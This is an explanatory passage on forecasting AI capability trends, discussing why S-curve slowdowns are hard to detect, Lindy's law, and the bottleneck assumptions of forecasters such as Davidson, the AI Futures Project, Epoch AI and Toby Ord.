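A slowdown is often the first thing people predict when they learn that technologies follow S-curves. If all exponential growth eventually levels off, they say, AI may do so before it becomes dangerous. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander accepts that growth must end some day but says this tells us very little about when. ("Sigmoid" is another word for an S-shaped curve.)

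Alexander gives examples of forecasters predicting too early that a trend would level off. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, but the rates kept falling. Energy forecasters repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to slow, but it didn't. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to METR's time horizons and predicted that progress would soon level off. (A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.) According to Alexander, the next model released was well above their curve.

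The formula for the logistic curve shows why these forecasts are so difficult. At any moment, the curve is below the exponential it started out on by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has already reached:

$$\frac{P_{\text{exponential}} - P}{P_{\text{exponential}}} = \frac{P}{L}$$

At 5% of the ceiling, the curve is only 5% below the exponential trend, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. Suppose performance at first doubles every four months and measurements may be off by 25%. An analyst can't be sure of a bend until the curve reaches a quarter of its ceiling, and it reaches half only six months later. METR's estimates for the best models are less precise than that, so an analyst using them could easily miss an approaching bend or see one that isn't there.

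For people who don't trust any model of what drives AI, Alexander recommends a default called Lindy's law, on which a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. Suppose you are equally likely to be looking at a trend at any point in its life. If it has lasted $a$ years, the chance that it ends within the next $s$ years is

$$\frac{s}{a + s}.$$

Alexander dates the current trend from about 2019, which makes it seven years old. It then has a 22% (2/9) chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least seven more. In the worked forecast, the same rule gives about a 30% chance that the trend ends before the company has enough compute.

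The answer depends heavily on when the trend began, and Lindy's law includes no rule for choosing that date. Epoch AI dates the latest acceleration in AI capabilities to April 2024. If the trend began then, it was only two years old when Alexander wrote, and by Lindy's law it had a 50% chance of ending within another two years.

The best reply to Alexander is that we know too much about AI to rely on Lindy's law. Much of AI's recent progress came from spending that has grown far faster than the world economy, and spending can't keep growing that fast for long. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend, whatever its shape so far. Alexander's examples also leave out many trends that did bend. For instance, the official airspeed record for jet aircraft has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976, and Alexander himself says that a sensible engineer and economist might have predicted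 that limit. He would probably accept much of this reply, since he prefers forecasts based on how a process works and offers Lindy's law only to people who don't have such a forecast.

Progress can also slow down and still reach a dangerous level. In the worked example, suppose growth in effective compute drops from twelvefold a year to 3.5-fold a year after the first year. The company still reaches its target, but after about five years instead of three. To conclude that AI will never reach a dangerous level, a forecaster has to estimate the ceiling on progress as well as identify a slowdown.

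### How current forecasters treat bottlenecks

Most detailed forecasts assume an answer to whether an idea is missing. According to a summary from Open Philanthropy, Davidson's framework assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up current methods rather than discovering a new paradigm. The model can represent better algorithms as additional effective compute, but it has no equivalent of the yearly 10% chance in the worked example. Its dates are therefore too early if AGI requires a missing idea that more effective compute can't replace. They could also be too late if a new method needed far less compute.

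The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has built on this line of work. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson and Epoch AI split research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute it would take to automate them. In those models, progress depends on both automated labour and compute for experiments. The project's own model also treats the two as imperfect substitutes and adds research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run, which makes it mainly a several-inputs forecast.

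One milestone in the AI Futures Project's model is the automated coder, reached when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. If AI wrote nearly all of a company's code but the company's research hardly sped up, that would be good evidence against his shorter forecasts. It would suggest that experiments, or the judgement needed to choose them, limit progress more than the model assumes. If research sped up even at a company whose supply of chips had stopped growing, his forecasts should move earlier.

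In a report on AI in 2030 that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI concluded that developers could probably overcome bottlenecks in compute, power and data. This is mostly a resource forecast, because it extrapolates inputs first and then performance. Long delays to the largest data centres, which Epoch AI has warned about, would be a reason to lower the forecast. It would be more surprising if compute grew on schedule but capabilities stopped improving. The missing input would then be something the report doesn't list, as the last-step view predicts.

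Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, focuses more on how much each increase in compute achieves. In an October 2025 essay, he estimated from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much while it answers. Developers could afford large early increases because reinforcement learning had been a tiny part of their total compute. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase is very expensive. On his account, progress could slow even if companies have plenty of chips by today's standards and no single idea is missing. It would count against his view if capabilities kept rising at the recent rate for several years after reinforcement learning became a large share of training costs, unless spending rose even faster to pay for it.

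People who expect a missing step to hold AI back can make testable forecasts too. In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel guessed that by about 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does. No company seems to have shown such a system yet. If one appeared after a single new method, and the value of AI then rose sharply at companies that already had the chips, that would be strong evidence for the last-step view. If AI took over most office work while still learning poorly on the job, the lack of continual learning would turn out not to have been what held AI back.
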